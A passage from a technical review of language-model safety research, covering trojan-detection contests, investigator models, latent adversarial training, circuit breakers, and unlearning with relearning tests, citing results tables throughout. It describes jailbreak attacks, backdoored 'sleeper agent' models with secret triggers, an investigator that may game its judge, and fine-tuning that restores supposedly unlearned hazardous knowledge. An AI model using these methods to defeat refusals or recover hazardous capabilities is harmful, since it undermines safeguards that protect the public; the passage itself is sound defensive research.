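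Both perfect entries also compared the trojaned classifier with a clean one. This comparison makes the task much easier, including for black-box methods. A tester could run the standard set of 50,000 validation photos through both classifiers and look at the photos that only the trojaned one labels as, say, salmon. The researchers had set their trigger detector to pick out about one training photo in 1,500 for each object. If the objects are equally common in the validation photos, each secret trojan would produce about 6 to 13 such mistakes, and most of the salmon photos would have a chair in them. None of the published entries used this method.

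The benchmark and the contest together produced several methods that helped people recognise all the pasted pictures and everyday objects, but styles remained difficult. Casper and colleagues warn in the 2023 paper that real bugs may be much harder to find, because planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the model's answer.

### Gradient search and investigator models

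For current language models, the main alternatives are gradient search and a second model that writes the test prompts. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains such investigator models. The user describes a behaviour in words, and the investigator writes prompts that are likely to produce it. In the terms of probability theory, it learns to sample prompts $x$ given a behaviour $y$:

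$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor favours prompts that were plausible to begin with, and the second favours prompts that produce the behaviour. Gradient search doesn't favour plausible prompts unless someone adds plausibility as a condition.

The trained investigators outperformed baseline attacks on models' refusals, and they also found prompts that led models to make up facts or behave strangely. Gradient search is poorly suited to eliciting these last two behaviours because it needs a differentiable score, such as the probability of one particular answer. Strange behaviour can take many forms, and a language model can judge them all from a description. But the paper acknowledges that an investigator may learn to produce answers that satisfy the model judging them without showing the behaviour.

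Gradient search needs the weights, so only the developer can use it directly on a closed model. It also starts again for each new goal. An investigator takes a lot of compute to train, but can then write prompts for many goals with little extra compute. If training takes $F$ units of compute, and each new goal takes $g$ with gradient search and $s$ with the investigator, the investigator uses less compute overall after $F/(g-s)$ goals. A developer testing one narrow failure may therefore still prefer gradient search, but one checking hundreds of behaviours before a release probably won't.

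A gradient search also tends to produce strings that no user would type. These strings show that a determined attacker could cause the failure, but they give little evidence about ordinary use. Prompts in ordinary language are better evidence, and a developer can change them one detail at a time to look for the cause. The investigators in the 2025 paper sent only single messages. Anthropic's automated audits, described in the sections on evaluation awareness and hidden aims, extend the idea to long conversations.

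### Whether understanding finds failures that black-box search misses

None of these cases included a serious black-box search, so none clearly shows that understanding the model helped find a failure such a search would have missed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) also lists better red-teaming, the search for inputs that cause unsafe outputs, as an open problem.

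The closest recent case is the loan experiment by Cyberey and colleagues, in which steering a gender vector pointed to a bias that one black-box test had missed. But that black-box test was weak. Testing with strongly gendered first names also revealed the bias, and a careful tester would probably have tried this anyway, because names are a standard way to test for discrimination.

By contrast, in the audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the model's activations helped agents explain its odd habits but not find significantly more of them. The agents could already bring out odd behaviour just by talking to the model.

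This pattern may exist partly because researchers have mostly studied failures that are easy to trigger. If a failure affects a share $p$ of the inputs sampled, a tester needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. The GPT-2 failure affects 23% of sentences with both names repeated, so a dozen such sentences would be enough. A failure that affects one input in a million would take about three million attempts.

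Failures that depend on several conditions can easily be that rare. With 1,000 possible objects, there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. If a developer could see from a model's features that a certain three would cause an error, they could skip nearly all of these combinations. But Carter and colleagues point out that their atlas is bad at showing how features combine. The trojans in the benchmark also depended on at most two conditions. A more informative contest would plant failures that need three or more conditions, withhold the clean model, and give the black-box team as much compute as the team using interpretability.

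## Training against perturbed activations

When testers find an input that makes a model fail, the developer can train the model to handle it correctly. Adversarial training automates this by repeatedly attacking the current model and training it on the attacks that worked. This covers only the failures that the attacking program finds. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested a Mistral 7B model trained with R2D2, an adversarial training method that uses gradient search to find text that gets past the model's refusals. Gradient search succeeded against the trained model only 8% of the time, but two attacks that reword the request in ordinary language succeeded 60% and 69% of the time.

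Backdoors, the language-model equivalent of the trojans in the previous section, are even harder to train against, because a developer who can't guess the trigger has no examples to use. R2D2 is also slow, since finding one attack takes about 2,570 passes through the model.

Latent adversarial training changes the activations directly instead of searching for an input. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) reason that activations represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so it may be easier to trigger a failure by changing activations than by finding a prompt. They hope that a model that behaves well under such changes will also behave well on inputs that nobody tried. They are not trying to defend against attackers who can edit activations.

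### The inner and outer steps

Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model up to a chosen layer and $g_\theta$ the rest. For a prompt $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, the method solves

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\boldsymbol{\delta}_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. In the inner step, the weights $\theta$ stay fixed while a program looks for the change $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. In the outer step, the change stays fixed while training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The program then discards the change and searches for a new one on the next batch. After training, the model runs without any added change.

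Take a toy model with two activations, whose later layers compute a refusal score

$$s = 3h_1 + 4h_2 - 4$$

and refuse with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A harmful request produces $\mathbf{h} = (1, 0.5)$, so $s = 1$ and the model refuses 73% of the time. The gradient of the loss is $(-0.81, -1.08)$, which has length 1.34. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the program shrinks this to

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = (-0.3, -0.4)$$

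The activations become (0.7, 0.1), the score falls to −1.5 and the model refuses only 18% of the time. One outer step with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the score to roughly $3.29h_1 + 4.04h_2 - 3.59$. The model now refuses 29% of the time with the perturbation and 85% without it.

One inner step finds the worst change here because the score is linear. In a transformer, the gradient varies between points, so the program typically repeats the step eight or ten times, shrinking the change whenever it exceeds the limit. Developers also train the model on ordinary requests with unperturbed activations, because it could otherwise reduce the loss by refusing everything.

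Choosing the layer and the limit takes trial and error. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and settled on fairly early ones in transformers, such as layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. They write that the size of a change is hard to interpret and that they know of no principled way to choose it.

Many of these changes put the model into states that no input would produce. That was a serious objection to using steering to predict behaviour, but it matters less here. Training against an impossible state may waste effort or weaken some abilities, but it doesn't mislead anyone about how the model behaves. Casper and colleagues reduced the waste by keeping each changed activation within the range seen in the current batch.

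### Training when nobody knows the failure

The formula above describes the untargeted version, in which the inner step only pushes the model away from the correct answer. Casper and colleagues tested it by planting trojans in three models and then fine-tuning on clean data. They compared it with adversarial training on perturbed inputs (embeddings, for text) and with random changes to the activations.

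On images, the method gave the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. It improved the trade-off, measured as the area under a curve, by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by pasted patches. For trojans triggered by natural objects, the improvement was only 1.5% greater. On a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%.

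Results on Llama 2 7B were inconsistent. Two versions of the model, each trained on a different dataset, contained the same eight trojans. Perturbing activations removed the trojans better than perturbing embeddings in one version, but worse in the other. In some runs, all three kinds of training made a trojan stronger. A developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't check whether this has happened, which limits how far anyone can rely on the untargeted version of the method.

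### Aiming at a particular failure

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the inner step a target. It now looks for the change that makes a chosen bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$ most likely:

$$\min_{\lVert\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\boldsymbol{\delta}_i),\,\tilde{y}_i\big)$$

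The outer step trains the model to give the good answer despite the perturbation. This requires examples of bad answers, but not prompts that elicit them. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each, and this usually worked better than perturbing a single layer.

For jailbreaks, they started from refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. They added perturbations to both the embeddings and the activations. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B in percent.

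| | Original | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewords the request | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Gradient search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient search (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus gradient search | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

The average success rate of the five attacks fell from 21.8% to 7.2% with refusal training and to 2.2% with perturbations. Refusal training, the behavioural baseline, therefore achieved about three quarters of the total reduction, without lowering the MMLU score and with a ninth of the compute. Perturbations helped most against reworded requests, where refusal training alone made the model slightly worse.

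Sheshadri and colleagues also compared their method with R2D2 on Llama 2 7B. Their method did as well or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The resulting model was also more robust on average than one trained by perturbing embeddings alone. The untargeted version of the method matched the targeted one against some attacks and did much worse against others.

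The gains on backdoors were larger. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that another team had trained to give harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword. They fine-tuned each with DPO on pairs of harmless and harmful answers, with and without perturbations. As a further baseline, they ran DPO on prompts containing a red team's guesses at the keywords. A separate model scored the answers to prompts that contained the real keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. The table covers four of the five models.

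| Model | Untreated | DPO | DPO with guessed keywords | DPO with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 |

Adding perturbations to DPO lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. The perturbations don't seem to have removed the backdoors completely, since models B, C and D scored about 3.9 to 4.0 when the keyword was absent. But training with perturbations still outperformed a behavioural method that had been given an advantage.

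Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their result when they suggest that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. They didn't know the keywords, but they knew that the hidden behaviour was harmful answers and had plenty of harmful text to use as a target. If a model hid some unknown kind of behaviour, the developer would have to fall back on the untargeted version.

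### Unlearning that lasts

An unlearned model often regains the lost knowledge after a little fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore added perturbations to two unlearning methods, optimizing them on the text the model was supposed to forget. They then retrained each model on two passages of that text. Retraining recovered 75% of the lost performance in models unlearned without perturbations and 60% in models unlearned with them.

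The individual comparisons are noisy. With RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, scores on hazardous biology questions after retraining were 50.3% without perturbations and 43.0% with them, with standard errors of 6 and 7 points. Perturbations lowered this method's MMLU score by about 1 point. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, they made it harder to restore the model's familiarity with the story by putting a summary in the prompt, and lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

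A larger comparison did not confirm the benefit for hazardous knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, which scored 70% on the biology questions before unlearning. RMU alone reduced this to 26%, and the most effective tampering with the weights or activations raised it to 57%. With perturbations added, the model scored higher both before tampering (32%) and after it (64%). Casper was also a senior author of the 2024 paper, so this unfavourable result doesn't come from a rival. The teams used different models and tuned the methods separately, but this evidence gives developers little reason to count on perturbations to make unlearning last.

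### Perturbing embeddings

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) perturb the embeddings that enter the first layer. This is much faster than searching for text. Updating the model on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains the model to make a safe answer more likely and a harmful one less likely under the perturbation. The training also includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. On Zephyr 7B, attacks in which another model reworded the requests succeeded 10% of the time after CAT and 40% after R2D2. On Mistral 7B and the small model Phi-3 mini, such attacks still often succeeded after CAT. A variant based on preference training stopped every attack on Phi-3 mini, but the test had only 40 requests.

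The same fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness, so the robustness came from the perturbations. Larger perturbations made models more robust but less capable, and standard benchmarks can fail to show part of this loss of capability. The R2D2 model refused the request "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely, because it had learned in training to refuse commands phrased in a certain style. MMLU scores did not show this problem because researchers usually run MMLU without the chat format in which the model had learned to refuse.

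Later research has built on CAT. *MixAT* (2025) adds some text attacks to the training, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its running time as comparable. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theory of why perturbing embeddings should protect against text attacks. Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. Among the unlearned models Che and colleagues tested, those that resisted perturbed embeddings and activations also tended to resist attack prompts.

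### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues do without the inner step. Their circuit breakers rely on the idea that many different attacks end in the same place, with the model representing and writing harmful content. They fine-tune the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be an activation in the original model and $\mathbf{h}'$ the corresponding one in the new model. For harmful text the loss is

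$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{h}')\big)$$

and for ordinary text it is

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{h}'\rVert$$

The first loss reaches zero once the new activation is at least 90 degrees from the old one. Later layers then can't use it to continue the harmful answer, and the model produces a refusal or incoherent text. The second loss keeps the model's other activations as they were. Training starts with most of the weight on the first loss and gradually moves it to the second.

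With circuit breakers, the average success rate over ten tests, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. The R2D2 model averaged 31.7%. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, circuit breakers lowered Mistral's score only from 7.60 to 7.53, while the R2D2 model scored 6.00. Later tests, including those in Schwinn (2024), *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, broke these defences much more often than the original results suggested.

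Gray Swan AI, where several of the researchers worked, combined circuit breakers with other methods in a version of Llama 3 8B called Cygnet. There is little public evidence that large developers use any of these methods. The recent examples are research projects on small open models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses latent adversarial training to stop three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from leaking information. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses it to train models to keep rejecting undesirable statements about personality while perturbations push them to agree.

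### Would understanding the activations help?

Latent adversarial training does not rely on descriptions of the model's features, because its inner step only follows a gradient. CAT and circuit breakers don't rely on them either, although Zou and colleagues drew on research into how models represent concepts when they developed circuit breakers. The success of these methods is therefore evidence for the value of white-box access, but little evidence for or against the value of interpretability.

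If interpretability research identified the direction that attacks exploit, researchers could perturb it without a gradient search. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, did this with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. They first showed that four kinds of attack shift activations away from refusal along this direction. When they restored the activations along it to their usual value, the attacks largely stopped working.

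Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests while this direction is missing. It recomputes the direction every four training steps because the model's representation of refusal can change during training. The table shows their results on Llama 3 8B. The second column averages the success rates of the four attacks, and the last column gives the number of passes needed per training example.

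| Training | Attack success (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Forward / backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 65.9 | 7.24 | – |
| Refusal examples only | 16.5 | 65.0 | 6.85 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 12.4 | 64.4 | 6.66 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 9.2 | 65.0 | 6.94 | 11 / 11 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.0 | 63.8 | 6.54 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.8 | 65.2 | 6.98 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT made models at least as robust as the gradient methods did, with about a ninth of the computation. Its lead over CAT was wider on the other two models, at 18.4% against 27.0% on Mistral 7B and 9.2% against 12.0% on Gemma 7B. This is the best evidence that understanding can improve training against perturbations. ReFAT meets the strict definition because it depends on knowing what the direction does.

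Differences in training data may explain part of the result, however, because Yu and colleagues used the latent adversarial model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released rather than training their own. The refusal baseline was also weak. It was trained only to imitate refusals, while the version that did so well for Sheshadri and colleagues was also trained to make harmful answers less likely.

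ReFAT's saving in compute may also be smaller than it looks. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a single inner step gave about as much robustness as ten, with a slightly worse effect on ability. Training with one step would take roughly two forward and two backward passes, which is close to ReFAT's cost, and it requires no knowledge of refusal. Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random ones and found that it was close to the most damaging when taken from the last few layers. But random directions are a weak comparison in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a single gradient step would have been a harder test.

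Training against one direction also misses any failures that the direction doesn't capture. ReFAT's remaining failures often involved replies in other languages or in slang, unlike the plain English instructions that Yu and colleagues used to compute the direction. A gradient search doesn't depend on a particular set of contrasting examples.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, use a different idea from interpretability, that only some neurons matter for a given behaviour. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, which doesn't require knowing what the neuron represents. They then remove the lowest-scoring quarter and run the inner step on this smaller model, which reduces the computation in each training step by about 20%. Adding a more efficient way of updating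 the model increases the saving to about 30%, but moderately reduces robustness. They tested only classifiers.

Nobody has yet shown that understanding a model's internals leads to a better choice of layer. He et al. found that their correction works better in early or middle layers than in late ones. This is consistent with interpretability findings about late layers, but they established it by trying the alternatives. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* perturbs four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the model's depth, in every model it trains.

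## Removing knowledge so that it does not come back

The training methods in the previous section mostly teach a model not to use its knowledge. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, so that an attacker who gets past the refusals still can't extract it. This matters most for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

After unlearning, a model should do badly on the material it was meant to forget and as well as before on everything else. Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, since a model that writes gibberish meets the first and an unmodified model meets the second.

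Most experiments use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to test whether hazardous knowledge has been removed. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, and a model's score serves as a proxy for its hazardous knowledge. The benchmark also includes texts to forget and harmless texts on related subjects to retain. To test whether the model has kept its other knowledge, researchers mostly use MMLU.

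### What a score of 25% means

Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

Llama 3 8B scored 70% on the biology questions before unlearning, which gives $k = 0.6$, and 26% after unlearning with RMU, which gives $k \approx 0.01$. On 1,273 questions, guessing would score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of cases, so 26% is indistinguishable from guessing.

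But the formula assumes that the model answers whenever it can. A model that always picks "A" also scores about 25% if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, and it may know every one of them. So does a model whose computation breaks down whenever a question sounds like microbiology. (A score far below 25% would actually be evidence of knowledge, because a model can't avoid the right answers that reliably without recognising them.)

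Che and colleagues combine both halves of the goal in one number. Let $W$ and $W'$ be the WMDP accuracy before and after unlearning, and $U$ and $U'$ a weighted average of three tests of general ability. The unlearning score is

$$S = \frac{(W - W') - (U - U')}{W - 0.25}$$

An untouched model scores 0 and a perfectly unlearned one scores 1. With RMU, $W$ fell by 0.44 and $U$ by 0.06, so $S = 0.38/0.45 \approx 0.84$. This score is high, but the formula doesn't measure whether the knowledge can come back.

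### Overwriting activations with a random direction

RMU stands for representation misdirection for unlearning. Besides pushing activations on the forget texts towards a random direction, it keeps those on the retain texts close to their original values. If $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation in the original model, $\mathbf{h}'$ the same activation in the new one and $\mathbf{u}$ a fixed random direction, the training loss is

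$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}' - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h}\rVert^2$$

The number $c$ sets the length of the random vector, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the retain texts. Circuit breakers are similar, but they only require the new activation to be unlike the old one. Neither method requires knowing what any activation represents.

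Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues applied RMU to the small model Gemma 2 2B in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). The model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 58.6% to 31.5%, but its accuracy on four MMLU subjects did not fall.

The blog post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that RMU training makes the model fill its residual stream with junk on hazardous text. Projecting out a single direction removed the junk, which made the model mostly coherent again and restored a large part of the lost knowledge, though not all of it. So RMU mainly masks the knowledge, but it also has some deeper effect that removing one direction doesn't undo.

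### Clamping SAE features

Clamping means holding a feature of a sparse autoencoder at a fixed value while the model runs. To unlearn biology this way, researchers find features that fire often on the forget texts and rarely on the retain texts, and set them to a negative value whenever they fire. An early version worked less well than RMU. Khoriaty and colleagues noticed that features are rarely at exactly zero, so a clamp that acts on anything above zero acts far too often. They added a threshold. When a chosen feature passes it, Clamp Prime clamps that feature, while Refusal Clamp clamps a different one, which an automated description links to refusal.

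| Gemma 2 2B | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU subjects (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6 | 57.1 | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5 | 58.3 | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9 | 55.2 | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2 | 53.5 | 0.823 |

The combined score multiplies the share of above-chance MMLU accuracy that the model keeps by the share of above-chance WMDP accuracy that it loses. Khoriaty and colleagues list fewer side effects than RMU among their contributions, but their table shows that RMU kept more MMLU accuracy, while clamping removed more WMDP accuracy. Only Refusal Clamp beat RMU on the combined score, by 0.016. The MMLU subjects contain only 725 questions in total, so a shift of one standard error in the MMLU result would change the combined score by about 0.05, more than Refusal Clamp's lead.

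It is also doubtful how much of this is interpretability. Clamp Prime chooses features by counting how often they fire on two sets of texts, so it would work just as well with the descriptions scrambled. Refusal Clamp does use a description, but it sets the refusal feature to a strongly negative value, which ought to make refusals less likely. When the researchers tried to force answers out of the clamped model with an adversarial search, it wrote gibberish. That looks more like general disruption than like refusal, and clamping some unrelated feature in its place would be a useful control. (RMU also withstood this search, which Khoriaty and colleagues take as a sign that their attack was too weak.)

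A more basic limitation is that clamping does not change the weights, so anyone who has them can run the model without the clamp, as Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge. Clamping can therefore protect a model only if the developer keeps the weights private. *CRISP* (2025) tries to fix this by using SAE features to guide lasting changes to the weights.

### Editing only the parts that store a fact

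*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) uses interpretability in the strict sense. It distinguishes the parts of a model that look up a fact from the parts that extract it for the answer. For example, when a prompt names a basketball player, the lookup parts add information about the player's sport to the residual stream, and the extraction parts then use it to raise the logit for "basketball".

Researchers usually choose which parts to edit by measuring how strongly each one affects the output, which favours the extraction parts because they act directly on the logits. In the paper's comparison on a set of factual associations, edits guided by two standard localisation methods, and edits with no localisation, changed a larger proportion of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. The model then still looks up the fact, which may reach the output from the residual stream by another route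 if the question is reworded or the model is fine-tuned a little. The paper therefore edits only the lookup parts and argues that this makes unlearning more robust. The comparison explains why other edits might be fragile, but it can't show that the paper's edit is robust, because that edit changes only lookup parts by design.

A single fact involves many neurons. In their November 2026 work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct until the model got a fact wrong. According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), this took between 44 and 273 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When they intervened on the neurons behind the fact that García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another Latin American author, instead. So it is possible to edit a chosen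 fact, but the same neuron can serve unrelated facts. For example, one neuron adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and switching it off would affect both.

Removing a whole concept is harder still. Editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that removing a concept such as uranium this way would require listing and editing every relation involving uranium that the model has learned. In the paper's experiments, this approach worked less well than methods that target the concept as a whole.

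### Relearning tests

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model and measures the share of its lost performance that comes back. The same idea and measure apply to eliciting a capability from a password-locked model. Che and colleagues attacked eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B with adversarial prompts and with tampering, which covers fine-tuning, pruning weights and perturbing activations. Brief fine-tuning was especially effective. The table leaves out the combination of RMU and latent adversarial training, which the previous section covered. All columns but MT-Bench are percentages, and the last is calculated from the others.

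| Method | WMDP biology | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 | – |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 | 93 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 | 70 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 | 88 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 | 102 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 | 91 |
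| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 | 19 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 | 85 |

Circuit breakers had the highest unlearning score, 0.96. Prompting recovered almost nothing, but tampering recovered nine tenths of what was lost, so someone who tested the model only by prompting would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

TAR (tamper attack resistance) was the only method that held up well. But its MT-Bench score shows that the model could barely hold a conversation, so it had lost much more than its knowledge of hazardous biology.

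The first row of the table is some evidence that fine-tuning uncovers the missing facts rather than teaching them to the model, since the same attacks raised the original model's score by only one point. Fine-tuning was also too brief to teach much. For six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights raised the score by more than 25 points.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a cleaner test in October 2024. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about other facts that nobody could work out from the first set. 新智元 reports that accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. This slightly overstates the recovery, because accuracy includes lucky guesses. If a model originally scored 70%, 88% of that is 61.6%, which is about 81% of the way from chance back to the original score. Still, the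 fine-tuning data didn't contain these other facts, so most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on material unrelated to the hazard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that a handful of such examples restored most of the hazardous capability of a model unlearned with RMU. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning, because both mainly hide what the model knows. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) mentions that the knowledge can also return by accident through unrelated operations such as quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

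The shape of the training loss partly explains why unlearning is easy to undo. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes work which found that NPO, a common unlearning method based on preference training, leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights is enough to reverse the unlearning. Researchers have therefore tried to train models towards flatter minima, where small changes matter less. This may make relearning harder, but so far defences have tended to fail once attackers vary their settings, so surviving one fine-tuning run is weak evidence that a defence works. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested a number of well-known methods against relearning attacks at a range of learning rates and found that none could prevent relearning.

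Relearning tests are useful even for a model whose weights will never leave the company, because a developer can use fine-tuning to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might bring out. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks on 64 of 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own unpublished prompt attacks, which most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65.

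### How the knowledge stays hidden

Relearning tests show that knowledge survives unlearning, but not how the training hid it. Ideally, one would read this directly from the weights. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) do so for two-layer networks in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, but their framework doesn't extend to large models. Shone and Dunlap took a less direct approach, studying 23 public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

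Shone and Dunlap first changed how the test was scored. Normally the model picks a letter, and by this measure some of the models had fallen to nearly 25%. They removed the letters and compared the probability that the model gave to the text of each answer. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

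This count is the study's main result, and it didn't require interpretability. Anyone who can see a model's output probabilities can repeat it. But it needs a baseline, because a model that knew nothing about cybersecurity would rank the right answer first at least a quarter of the time, and more often if right answers tend to sound more plausible than wrong ones.

The neurons were useful for explaining the result. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron in the original, and found two patterns:

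- The methods that do best on the standard test work like a backdoor whose trigger is text about cybersecurity. On such text, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly as before, while on other text they stay weak. Their output is noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer.
- Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR seem to let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the end. They do so by amplifying neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50 and in TAR by up to several hundred. The damage therefore spreads to unrelated subjects, which fits the poor fluency that Che and colleagues found in their TAR models.

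Shone and Dunlap then tested the first explanation by undoing the change. In some of the models, returning a few dozen neurons to their original state moved right answers back to first place, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing. Making the model forget a single fact usually took dozens or hundreds of neurons, so a few dozen are unlikely to hold the answers to many separate questions. Restoring them therefore probably did not simply put the deleted knowledge back.

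Another experiment avoids the objection because it adds nothing back to the model. Unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifts the model's activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that shift, the right answer ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

### Whether a relearning test would have shown the same

A relearning test would very probably have been enough to reach the main conclusion, that most of these methods hide knowledge instead of removing it. Deeb and Roger had reached the same conclusion two years earlier by fine-tuning alone, and so had Łucki and colleagues. Fine-tuning is also simpler, and it measures what an attacker could achieve. Infobae notes that the neuron study did not assess whether any of the 23 models could give real help with a cyberattack.

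The K-FADE and CUT results, though, show that changing a model's activations can expose knowledge that comparing answer probabilities misses. Before the intervention, these models ranked the right answer first on fewer than half the questions, so they were among the nine models that appeared to have forgotten, if the percentages cover the same questions as the headline count. A relearning test might well have exposed the knowledge too, but removing a direction requires no fine-tuning, so the model can't have learned the answers during the test.

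TAR is a possible second exception. It resisted nearly all the fine-tuning that Che and colleagues tried, but the neuron study suggests that a TAR model still computes the answer before suppressing it. The two studies tested different subjects, biology and cybersecurity, so they don't directly contradict each other. A model can fail to relearn because the knowledge is gone or because the model has become hard to train, and examining its middle layers is one way to tell which.

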